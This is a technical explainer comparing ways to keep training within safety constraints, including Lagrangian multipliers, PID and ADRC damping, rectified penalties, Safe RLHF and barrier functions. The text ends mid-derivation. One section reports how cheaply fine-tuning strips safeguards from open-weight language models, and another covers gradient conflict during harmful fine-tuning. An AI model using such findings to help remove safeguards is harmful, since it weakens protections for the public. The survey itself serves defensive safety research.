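# Constraint methods for training that pushes towards unsafe behaviour: Lagrangian, barrier, projection and unlearning methods compared

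## What it means for training to push across a safety boundary

In machine learning, constrained training means improving a model at some task while keeping it within a limit. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a measured quantity called the objective. The objective may be a loss to minimise, such as the error in predicting the next word, or a reward to maximise, such as the points an agent earns in a simulation. The limit is a separate requirement, such as that a robot should not hit people or that a chatbot should not help anyone build a weapon. Often the objective and the limit do not conflict. Constrained training is hard when the model would score better by breaking the limit, because every training step then tends to move it towards the violation.

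Researchers encounter this case mainly in two settings. In safe reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error, and researchers count the violations they commit during training. With language models, a developer installs a safeguard, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and somebody later trains the model on new data. The usual remedies are to penalize violations, to build a barrier inside the boundary, to project whatever crosses the boundary back to the nearest permitted point, or to remove the capability that a violation would need. Comparing these remedies takes a little mathematics, nearly all of it in one dimension.

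### The boundary in one dimension

Suppose a model has a single parameter x, which can be thought of as how much it helps with risky requests, and is trained on the loss f(x) = (x − 2)². The gradient is the direction in which a small change in the parameters increases the loss fastest. With one parameter, it is the slope, f′(x) = 2(x − 2). Gradient descent repeatedly steps downhill by replacing x with x − η f′(x), where η is the step size. Starting from x = 0 with η = 0.1, the first four steps give 0.4, 0.72, 0.976 and 1.181, and x approaches 2, where the loss is zero.

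We now require x ≤ 1. Constraints conventionally require a function not to be positive, here g(x) = x − 1 ≤ 0, and the feasible set is the set of points that satisfy this. The run above leaves the feasible set on its fourth step. The best feasible point is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2, so ordinary training would keep increasing x. A constraint that changes the solution like this is binding. The limit x ≤ 3 would not be binding, since training would settle at x = 2 with or without it.

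The general test for such a solution is a set of four rules, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. They bring in one extra number λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

1. f′(x) + λ g′(x) = 0. The slope of the loss and the slope of the constraint, weighted by λ, cancel.
2. g(x) ≤ 0. The point is feasible.
3. λ ≥ 0.
4. λ g(x) = 0. Either the point lies on the boundary or the multiplier is zero.

If λ = 0 in the example, rule 1 gives x = 2, which breaks rule 2. So the solution must lie on the boundary, x = 1, where rule 1 becomes −2 + λ = 0 and λ = 2. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, works through the same problem and explains the sign of λ by rearranging rule 1 into −f′(1) = λ g′(1). The left side is the downhill direction, where the next training step would go. The right side is the direction out of the feasible set, scaled by λ. When λ is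 positive, the two directions coincide, which means that crossing the boundary would lower the loss. If λ were negative, the loss would fall towards the inside of the feasible set, so x = 1 would not be the best permitted point.

λ also measures how fast the best achievable loss falls as the limit is relaxed. If the limit becomes x ≤ 1 + u, that loss is (1 − u)², which falls at a rate of 2 per unit of relaxation at u = 0. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.02. Economists call this rate a shadow price, and it applies only to small changes. Moving the limit to 2 lowers the loss by 1, rather than the 2 expected from the rate at u = 0, and relaxing it further gains nothing.

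A solution can lie on the boundary even when the loss does not push across it. With the loss (x − 1)² and the same limit, the solution is again x = 1, but the multiplier is zero and removing the constraint changes nothing. For a convex problem like this one, roughly a single bowl with a straight-edged limit, any point that meets the four conditions is the best feasible point overall. Neural network losses are not convex, so a point that meets the conditions may be a poor local solution or not a minimum at all, and λ describes only the area near that point.

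### What is left once the constraint is gone

Suppose constrained training has finished at x = 1 and somebody resumes plain gradient descent with the same loss and step size but without the constraint. Each step now shrinks the remaining distance to 2 by a factor of 0.8, so after t steps

$$x_t = 2 - 0.8^{\,t}.$$

Once the constraint is removed, the parameter x reaches 1.2 after one step, about 1.49 after three and about 1.89 after ten. The first step has length 0.1 × 2, the step size times the multiplier. The push that the constraint had been balancing now moves x, so a larger multiplier during training means a faster departure afterwards, at least while the objective stays the same.

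The value x = 1 does not show how training reached it. A second model, trained on (x − 1)² with no constraint, would also stop at x = 1, and the two would respond identically to any later training. The constraint was part of the training procedure and left nothing in x to resist later changes. A real network has billions of parameters, so two networks that behave alike can differ in how much further training it takes to change them, and more durable safeguards may therefore be possible. But a safeguard is durable only if the parameters themselves make it hard to undo, and enforcing a limit in the training loop does not by itself ensure that.

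### Constraints on behaviour over time

A robot or a chatbot produces a course of actions, and the limit usually concerns the whole course. The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) that registers unsafe events, a discount factor γ that gives later events less weight, and a cost limit d. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. The problem is then

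$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

This is the one-dimensional problem with the policy in place of x, the negative of J_r in place of the loss, and J_c − d in place of g. For a fixed multiplier λ, it reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so λ is the amount of reward the agent loses per unit of cost.

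Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built eight families of tasks on this definition for *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. In one, a robot has to reach a series of goals on ground scattered with hazards. They designed the tasks so that pursuing a high reward usually reduces safety, and they call a trained policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

The 𝔼 in the formula means that the limit applies to the expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. A policy that incurs a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half has an average cost of 25, which is exactly at the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal CMDP policy can combine rare catastrophes with needless caution the rest of the time. When they trained a simulated car under an ordinary expected-cost limit, its mean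 cost was just under the limit, but individual episodes often exceeded it and sometimes incurred more than twice the permitted cost.

### Four things "hold" can mean

Whether a constraint "holds" therefore depends on when it must hold and over what. At least four definitions are in use, and they call for different methods.

The weakest requirement is that the constraint holds on average once training is over. Most constrained training of chatbots aims at this. The widely used Safe RLHF scheme maximises the expected helpfulness of answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, subject to an upper limit on their expected harmfulness (as described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small chatbot that reads both images and text under two such limits, allowing at most 10% harmful help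 on dangerous requests and at most 10% refusals on harmless ones. A model exactly at the first limit still helps with one dangerous request in ten. The average also depends on which prompts are used. Han's best version gave harmful help on 4.8% of held-out adversarial prompts, but on 12.8% of an unfamiliar set whose attacks hide the intent in specially optimised images.

A stricter requirement is that the constraint hold throughout training, which matters when the learning happens on real hardware. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for the policy πₙ used in every training episode n. They tested their method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. Because the car's response is uncertain, the method keeps an ensemble of learned estimates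 of it and requires the limit to hold under all of them. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout, whereas a version that applied the limit only to the average estimate had higher costs while learning. The method needs prior knowledge, in this case recorded driving data, because the problem has no sensible answer without a policy already known to be safe. Vignola and colleagues also note that most CMDP algorithms for continuous control are safe only at convergence. Whether this is a defect depends on where training takes place. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims for strict safety in the finished policy, assumes a simulator or other controlled setting where violations during learning do no damage.

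Even the race car's guarantee concerns the expected cost of an episode, which is different from a limit on every action. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's joints, which must stay below a maximum at every instant because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. Engineers often enforce such limits outside the learned policy, with a mechanism that corrects an action before the motors receive it. A CMDP can also express this kind of limit. One way, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe, is to make any violation lead to a failure state that the agent cannot leave and that carries a heavy penalty. Another is to set the cost limit to zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that the probability of a violation is zero. A positive limit doesn't rule out violations, and *SB-TRPO* criticises the field's habit of using positive limits for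 problems where the aim is never to enter an unsafe state.

The fourth meaning is that the constraint holds after someone else trains the model further. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than 200 dollars of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks that any safeguard applied to such a model survive adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training by someone who is trying to remove it. That is probably unattainable unless the amount of fine-tuning is limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk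 Management* (2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to increase the data and computing an attack requires. A claim that a constraint survives further training therefore means little unless it specifies how many examples, how many steps and how much computing the constraint can withstand.

Satisfying the constraint in one sense does not guarantee satisfying it in the next. In the one-dimensional example, a procedure that never lets x exceed 1 satisfies the constraint at every step of training, including the last, but one further step of unconstrained training takes x to 1.2.

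### How to tell whether a constraint binds

If a constraint does not bind, the model would have respected it without enforcement, so a low violation rate is not evidence that the enforcement method works. It is therefore worth checking whether the constraint binds before comparing methods. There are three tests for this, and each can give a misleading result.

The most direct way to test whether a constraint binds is to train without it and measure the violations. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an older benchmark of the same kind as CRAX, one task has two learning agents jointly control a simulated ant under a speed limit. Trained with a standard algorithm that ignores cost, they earn a reward of about 4,260 and incur a cost of 894. With a Lagrange multiplier added to the algorithm, they earn about 2,423 at a cost of zero, so this constraint almost certainly binds. A finer test varies the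 limit instead of removing it. If the reward rises as the limit loosens, the constraint is binding, and the slope shows how much reward each extra unit of allowed cost adds. Moghimi and Ávila Pires can trace this curve without retraining, because their policy takes the limit as an input.

For a physical robot, the unconstrained run may be too dangerous to do. The test can also wrongly suggest that the constraint has no effect. After three steps, the example run from x = 0 is at 0.976, still inside the boundary, but the next step crosses it. Stopping a real model's run too early can mislead in the same way, and the choice of test data can mislead too. Without any limit, Han's chatbot gave harmful help on 8.9% of the held-out prompts, which would meet a 10% limit. But the limit applied to the training prompts, which Han had selected for difficulty. Once the limit was in force and properly measured,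 the multiplier settled at about 1.9 and harmful help on the held-out prompts fell to 4.8%. The constraint was binding on the training prompts, although the held-out average had hidden this.

For methods that have a multiplier, λ, its value is the second test. These methods raise λ while the measured cost exceeds the limit and lower it, never below zero, while the cost is under the limit. Han distinguishes three cases by where λ settles. If it settles at zero, the constraint is inactive. If it settles between zero and the ceiling set by the programmer, the constraint binds, and λ is the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were loosened. If it settles at the ceiling, the constraint is still violated or only just met, and the ceiling determines the outcome instead of the limit.

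A single reading of the multiplier can be wrong for several reasons. The usual update adds up past violations, which makes the multiplier overshoot and oscillate, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. A value from the middle of a run therefore reflects the recent past as much as the present pressure. The multiplier also depends on units. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, it grows tenfold, even though the constraint binds no harder. When two constraints overlap, as two filters for the same kind of harm might, Lee's notes show that the total pressure can be split between their multipliers in any proportion, so either constraint alone may look idle. Finally, the multiplier responds to the measured cost, which may differ from the true cost. In one of Han's runs, the multiplier on refusals climbed to 2.8 because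 the automatic scorer overestimated them, although the chatbot was refusing only 2% of harmless requests.

The third test compares directions. Take the gradient of the task loss and the gradient of a safety loss, which is low when the model behaves safely, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert}.$$

A negative cosine between the two gradients means that a small enough step that improves the task worsens safety. At an exact solution with one binding constraint, the first KKT condition forces the gradients into opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 in any number of dimensions. Values measured in language models are much closer to zero. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data,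 −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16, an angle of about 99 degrees, when all of it was. Even so, with a quarter of the data harmful, plain fine-tuning left a four-billion-parameter model giving unsafe answers to 54% of harmful prompts. The run lasted about a thousand steps, and small losses of safety at each step add up.

The angle between the two gradients can be measured without a second training run. But it varies from batch to batch, so a single measurement is weak evidence. *NeuronGuard* (2026), for example, found a conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, but not all. The angle also doesn't show how far training will go. At x = 0, with the loss changed to (x − 0.9)², the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, yet training stops at 0.9 and never reaches the limit. It is more dangerous when the angle shows no conflict but training still makes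 the model unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that conflicting gradients are sufficient to cause a loss of safety but not necessary, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training can start at right angles to the safety-relevant directions and still curve into them.

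## Pricing violations with Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier can help find the solution of a constrained problem as well as describe it. In the running example, the multiplier at the solution is 2. Multiplying the constraint term x − 1 by 2 and adding it to the loss gives (x − 2)² + 2(x − 1), and gradient descent on this sum settles at x = 1. Nobody knows the right multiplier beforehand, so Lagrangian methods start with a guess and correct it during training.

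### The update rule

For a CMDP, the Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one formula:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost J_c.
2. Improve the policy for the combined reward r − λc, using any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

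Textbooks call the third step dual ascent and the whole loop a primal-dual method. The maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward violations. The loop adds little running time. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, timed it on two small tasks and found that it added about 5% to one and under 2% to the other.

Since the third step keeps adding up the excess cost, λ is in effect a running total of past violations. To see what follows from that, let x and λ in the one-dimensional example move continuously and at equal rates:

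$$\dot x=-2(x-2)-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=x-1,\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Starting from x = 0 and λ = 0, the multiplier stays at zero until x reaches the boundary, so nothing slows x on the way. With time counted from the moment of crossing, the solution is

$$x(t)=1+2t\,e^{-t},\qquad \lambda(t)=2-2(1+t)\,e^{-t}.$$

x peaks at t = 1 with a value of 1 + 2/e, about 1.74, which is nearly three quarters of the way from the limit to the unconstrained optimum. The multiplier at that moment is only 0.53. As it goes on rising towards 2, x falls back to 1. The method reaches the right answer, but by way of a violation. This isn't bad luck. λ can reach 2 only once the excess x − 1, summed over time, has also reached 2.

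### Step size, starting value and cap

A faster multiplier shortens the violation but can cause a second one. If λ moves ten times as fast, the net excess shrinks to 0.2 and x peaks at about 1.42. But λ then overshoots to 2.7, which pushes x down to 0.85, and x crosses the boundary again before it settles. The standard convergence proof, which Borkar published in 2005, instead requires the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, as *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) explains.

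Starting λ higher has limited benefit. Suppose the run begins at x = 0 with λ already at the correct value of 2. The constraint is slack while x is inside the boundary, so λ drifts down to 1.63, and x still overshoots to about 1.14. Ramirez and colleagues start λ at zero by default because they regard any other value as a hand-picked coefficient. Spoor and colleagues started at 1, whereas Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, started at 0.001. Both used a step size of 0.035 for the plain update.

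Many implementations also cap λ, because a huge multiplier makes the policy updates erratic. (Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ is another common remedy.) If the cap is too low, the policy can keep violating the limit. With a cap of 1 in the example, x would settle at 1.5. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid this by using a bound on the right multiplier. For any policy that meets the limit with a margin to spare, the right multiplier is at most the objective given up by switching to that policy, divided by the margin. In the example, x = 0 raises the loss from 1 to 4 and has a margin of 1, so the right λ is at most 3. Du and colleagues cap λ at twice the bound, but they say that in practice they tune the bound by hand, since computing it requires the optimal reward.

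### The dispute over fixed penalties

Keeping the coefficient c fixed would be simpler, but whether this works depends heavily on what c multiplies. Two versions of this method often go by the same name.

The usual method in deep learning minimises f(x) + c g(x) with a fixed coefficient c. In the example, the minimum is at x = 2 − c/2, so c = 1 gives x = 1.5, c = 3 gives x = 0.5, and only c = 2 gives the correct answer, x = 1. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the right coefficient is hard to guess because it sets how much f may worsen for each unit of improvement in g, while the developer wants g to reach a particular level. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for updating a multiplier, 15 worked. The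 classifier then reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a coefficient that worked, but each attempt requires another training run.

In non-convex problems, there may be no multiplier that leads to the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.52. But cos x + c sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the largest value of cos x. Even the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, 0.58, leads to π/2. In general, minimising a weighted sum misses any solution on a non-convex part of the trade-off curve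 between objective and constraint.

The second version minimises f(x) + c max(0, g(x)), a rectified penalty that penalises only the excess. In the example, any c of 2 or more puts the minimum exactly at x = 1, so overestimating c doesn't change the solution. The penalty applies at full strength from the first violation and, unlike a multiplier, doesn't weaken during a long safe stretch. In continuous time x would stop at the boundary instead of overshooting to 1.74. A rectified penalty also solves the cosine problem, where a coefficient above about 1.73 makes x ≈ 0.52 the overall minimum. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their critique, so the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

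Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue for the rectified version in language models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Their theorem says that the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if c ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the reward. The best policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that violates it can be optimal only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty, and the extra reward is at most R_max. This assumes rewards between 0 and R_max. If they can fall to −R_max, c must be twice as large. To keep the excess below 0.1 when rewards run from 0 to 10, c must be at least 100.

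Large coefficients can cause overshooting in real training, which moves in steps. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.1, a point at x = 1.1 jumps to 0.28 in a single update. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate coefficient by trial and did not use R_max, so their theorem doesn't cover the chatbot they trained. The theorem also applies only to the best policy under the penalty, which neural-network training may not find, and it limits expected harm over all prompts, not the harm of each answer. For a non-negotiable requirement, the rectified penalty still looks like the better of the two fixed versions, partly because the limit stays visible in the formula. Ramirez and colleagues point out that in a plain weighted sum, a developer can relax a safety requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning.

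### What a zero duality gap guarantees

A theorem rules out dents in the trade-off curve for the idealised reinforcement learning problem, even though neither reward nor cost is a convex function of the policy. Such dents would be a serious problem for multipliers.

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches. D(λ) is never below the best reward available within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit has J_c − d ≤ 0, so the λ term cannot lower its score. Minimising D over λ gives the tightest such bound, and the difference between that bound and the best reward within the limit is the duality gap. The cosine problem, which minimises a loss, has a gap because the best permitted loss is 0.87 but the best bound from any multiplier is 0.5. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that CMDPs have no gap if the class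 of policies is general enough. Randomness makes this plausible. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies gets the average of their rewards and the average of their costs, so the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a convex set.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. Spoor and colleagues quote the 2019 paper as saying nearly the opposite, that finding the right multiplier "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

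The theorem does not guarantee that a policy that is optimal under the correct multiplier will respect the limit. Suppose an agent chooses between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with no reward or cost. If the limit on expected cost is 0.5, the best permitted policy takes the risk half the time. The correct multiplier is 1, which makes both actions worth zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one that always takes the risk. A learner that fully optimises for each value of λ always takes the risk when λ is below 1 and never when it is above, so training swings between a policy that breaks the limit and one that earns nothing. The average over the run is right, but the final policy is still one of these two extremes. A rectified penalty with a coefficient of 1.5 would have made the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. More generally, because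 the duality gap is zero, any rectified coefficient above the correct multiplier makes the best policy in a CMDP respect the limit.

For this reason, guarantees for primal-dual training often apply to an average. For example, Du and colleagues' theorem covers a policy drawn at random from all K policies produced during training. Apart from errors due to limited data, its expected excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. A developer who deploys the last policy does not get this guarantee.

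The theorem holds only approximately for policies that a neural network can represent, and the 2019 paper notes that a zero duality gap does not mean the problem can always be solved. The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where one of these probabilities is known only to lie in a range and the policy must be safe for the worst value. The duality gap is then positive, and it vanishes when the range shrinks to a point. There may therefore be no multiplier that works for a robot that must stay safe under an uncertain model of its surroundings.

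None of this concerns safety during training. The one-dimensional example has no duality gap either, and x still goes to 1.74.

### Damping the multiplier

Engineers know the plain update as integral control, since it responds to the sum of past errors. Cruise controls and the controllers of industrial processes often add terms for the present error and its rate of change, a scheme called PID for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier in 2020:

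$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}\xi_j+K_D\,\Delta_k\Big),\qquad \xi_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d,$$

where Δ_k is the latest rise in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell, and implementations keep the running sum from going below zero. The proportional term acts as soon as the limit is exceeded, without waiting for the sum to build up. Adding one with K_P = 2 to the continuous-time example lowers the peak from 1.74 to about 1.44. The total excess, however, is still exactly 2, because the integral term must still climb to 2 by itself. The violation is lower but lasts longer: x needs about 9 units of time after the crossing to come within 0.05 of the limit, against about 5.4 without the extra term.

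The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, comes from optimisation theory and does much the same thing. It adds a term (c/2) max(0, g)² to the Lagrangian. When the constraint is violated, the gradient of this term acts like an extra multiplier of size c g, which is a proportional term. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proved the two methods equivalent, but only when training takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates, as is common in deep learning. The equivalence explains how damping can make dual ascent converge on a non-convex problem. Plain dual ascent never converges on the cosine problem, because the Lagrangian curves downwards for every λ. The squared term makes it curve upwards near the solution once c is large enough, about 1.54 for ε = 0.5. With enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the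 correct solution at every limit they tried.

How large the correction should be depends on how sharply the cost responds to a change in the policy, which Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, build into the update. If the cost exceeds the limit by g and its gradient has length ‖∇g‖, the shortest step back to the boundary has length g/‖∇g‖, to a first approximation. Their method therefore uses an effective multiplier

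$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where α sets what fraction of the excess to remove and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The correction is gentle where the cost is steep and forceful where it is flat. It disappears inside the boundary, so the solutions of the original problem do not change.

Zhang and colleagues borrow a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything that makes the cost drift, including noise and the changing policy, as one disturbance, and subtracts a running estimate of it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and declines smoothly to d. This allows a violation early in training to try to avoid larger swings later.

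### Evidence from simulated robots

Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, four in navigation and four with a speed limit. For each task, they tested 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared the best fixed value with the plain and PID updates at two cost limits. They used ten random seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,480 runs.

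No method won consistently, and the ranking changed with the limit even within a task. In a task where a simple robot has to reach a series of goals, the plain update kept the cost to 9.1 under a limit of 10 but earned a reward of only 6.6, while PID earned 22.3 at a cost of 27.5. At a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit on average, two of them by only about 0.5. Results often varied widely between seeds, so a method that is safe on average may still produce an unsafe run. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the real one to leave a margin.

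The maps partly explain this. In a task where the robot circles a track, tightening the limit reduces reward sharply below about 20 but only slightly above it. For a simulated hopper, the limit is restrictive below 25, has less effect between 25 and 300, and becomes restrictive again above 300. The usual benchmark limit of 25 can therefore be strict in one task and lenient in another, so results at a single limit are weak evidence of how a method performs in general.

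Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Zhang and colleagues used gains 100 to 1,000 times larger. Their study counted violations throughout training, as the share of episodes whose total cost exceeded 25. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and five seeds per task, they obtained the following rates, with the average cost per episode in brackets:

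| Task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% (84) | 85% (69) | 50% (34) |
| CarCircle | 47% (34) | 53% (31) | 21% (19) |
| RacecarGoal | 81% (54) | 72% (49) | 47% (30) |
| RacecarPush | 58% (36) | 71% (50) | 47% (29) |

In CarButton, a wheeled robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. ADRC was clearly better there, but its average cost during training was still well above the limit. A policy can meet the constraint with a violation rate of 50%, because the limit applies to the average and a policy exactly on it may exceed it in half its episodes. On two of the four tasks, the plain update had fewer violations than PID.

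The improvement also depended on the learning algorithm. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience, about 99% of CarButton episodes exceeded the limit whichever update set the multiplier. In several tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO violated the limit in fewer than 1% of episodes under every update, so those tasks are of little use for comparing the methods. ADRC still needed tuning, although avoiding it is one of the method's selling points. On RacecarGoal, changing one of its controller gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

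Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods, looking mainly at the end of training. They used nine tasks, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. CSPO's average cost over the last 100 rounds was below the limit on all nine tasks, while the plain update exceeded it on four, usually slightly. CSPO also earned more reward than the plain update on eight tasks, including the hopper, where it earned 1,692 against 607. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, however, a rival method called FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the limit, against CSPO's 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so their method was tuned slightly by task type. They also counted violations only after the first 30% of training, which excludes the period when a multiplier that starts low causes most of its violations.

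The measurement period matters a good deal. In CarButton, the plain update finished at a cost of about 26 in the experiments of Belouadah and colleagues, but averaged 84 over the whole run in those of Zhang and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but a run can clearly end near the cost limit after many violations during training, which are easier to accept in a simulator than on real hardware.

### From Safe RLHF to its successors

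Training a chatbot is closer to the simulator case, because its bad answers during training go to a scoring program rather than the public. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports an early attempt to train a language model, the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca, with a multiplier. Training reduced the harm in its answers to hostile prompts, as measured by a learned cost model. *Safe RLHF* (2023) developed the approach into a full training method. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and each set of comparisons trains a separate scorer. The loop then alternates between updating the chatbot with PPO and updating λ. It estimates the cost from a moving average of the harm scores, so errors in those scores also affect λ.

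Its successor for images and text, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), spells out a multiplier rule that works on the logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k).$$

Here J_C is the cost measured relative to the limit. The logarithm keeps λ positive without a cut-off at zero, but it also makes updates smaller when λ is small. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ²J_C, so the same violation changes λ a hundred times less at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1. A multiplier that has become very small after a long safe stretch will be slow to rise again.

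Researchers now use Safe RLHF mostly as a baseline. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaced its multiplier with the fixed rectified penalty and its harm scorer with a new one. Pandit and colleagues tested both models on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. Their own scorer rated 106 of their model's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Human judges preferred their model by a much smaller margin, with a win rate of 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness across 1,172 prompts. Since both the scorer and the penalty changed, we can't tell from these results whether fixed penalties work better than multipliers.

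Other methods keep the constraint but change what it applies to or how they enforce it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence rather than in expectation, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Du and colleagues reduced the memory needed by building the penalty for violations into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward scorer. Their method trains two models, whereas Safe RLHF trains three. A Safe RLHF model still scored better on Safe RLHF's own test prompts, but the new method scored better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Du and colleagues fixed the multiplier λ at a value between 1 and 4 for most of these comparisons. When they let it adapt, starting from the model trained with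 λ = 2, less than an hour of further training improved the results significantly.

Lagrange multipliers have since been used again on robots, this time with large pretrained models in control. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm's policy inside a learned video model that predicts what the camera would see, so the violations needed to adjust the multiplier λ occur in predicted video. For each situation the policy proposes 16 courses of action, and a scorer predicts the probability of an unwanted contact at every step. The method limits the average of the 16 highest probabilities to 0.2 and updates λ by the plain rule with a step size of 0.05. In simulated tasks with obstacles, it succeeded without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best rival. None of the rivals combined a multiplier with a video model, so the comparison can't show how much the multiplier contributed.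 The method also judges each course of action only against the other 15 for the same situation, so if all 16 are equally dangerous, the safety term is zero, however large λ is.

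## Staying inside the boundary with barrier functions

A Lagrange multiplier starts to rise only after a violation, whereas a barrier takes effect while the constraint still holds, so in principle no violation has to come first. The name covers two rather different methods. A logarithmic barrier is a term in the training loss that grows without limit as the parameters approach the boundary. A control barrier function is a condition on a system in operation, such as a moving robot, that limits how fast the system may approach a dangerous state.

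### The logarithmic barrier

For a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, the barrier method minimises

$$f(x)-\mu\log(-g(x)),$$

where the weight μ is a small positive number. With the loss (x − 2)² and the limit x ≤ 1, this becomes (x − 2)² − μ log(1 − x). The extra term hardly matters far from the boundary, is infinite at x = 1 and has no value beyond it. Setting the slope to zero gives

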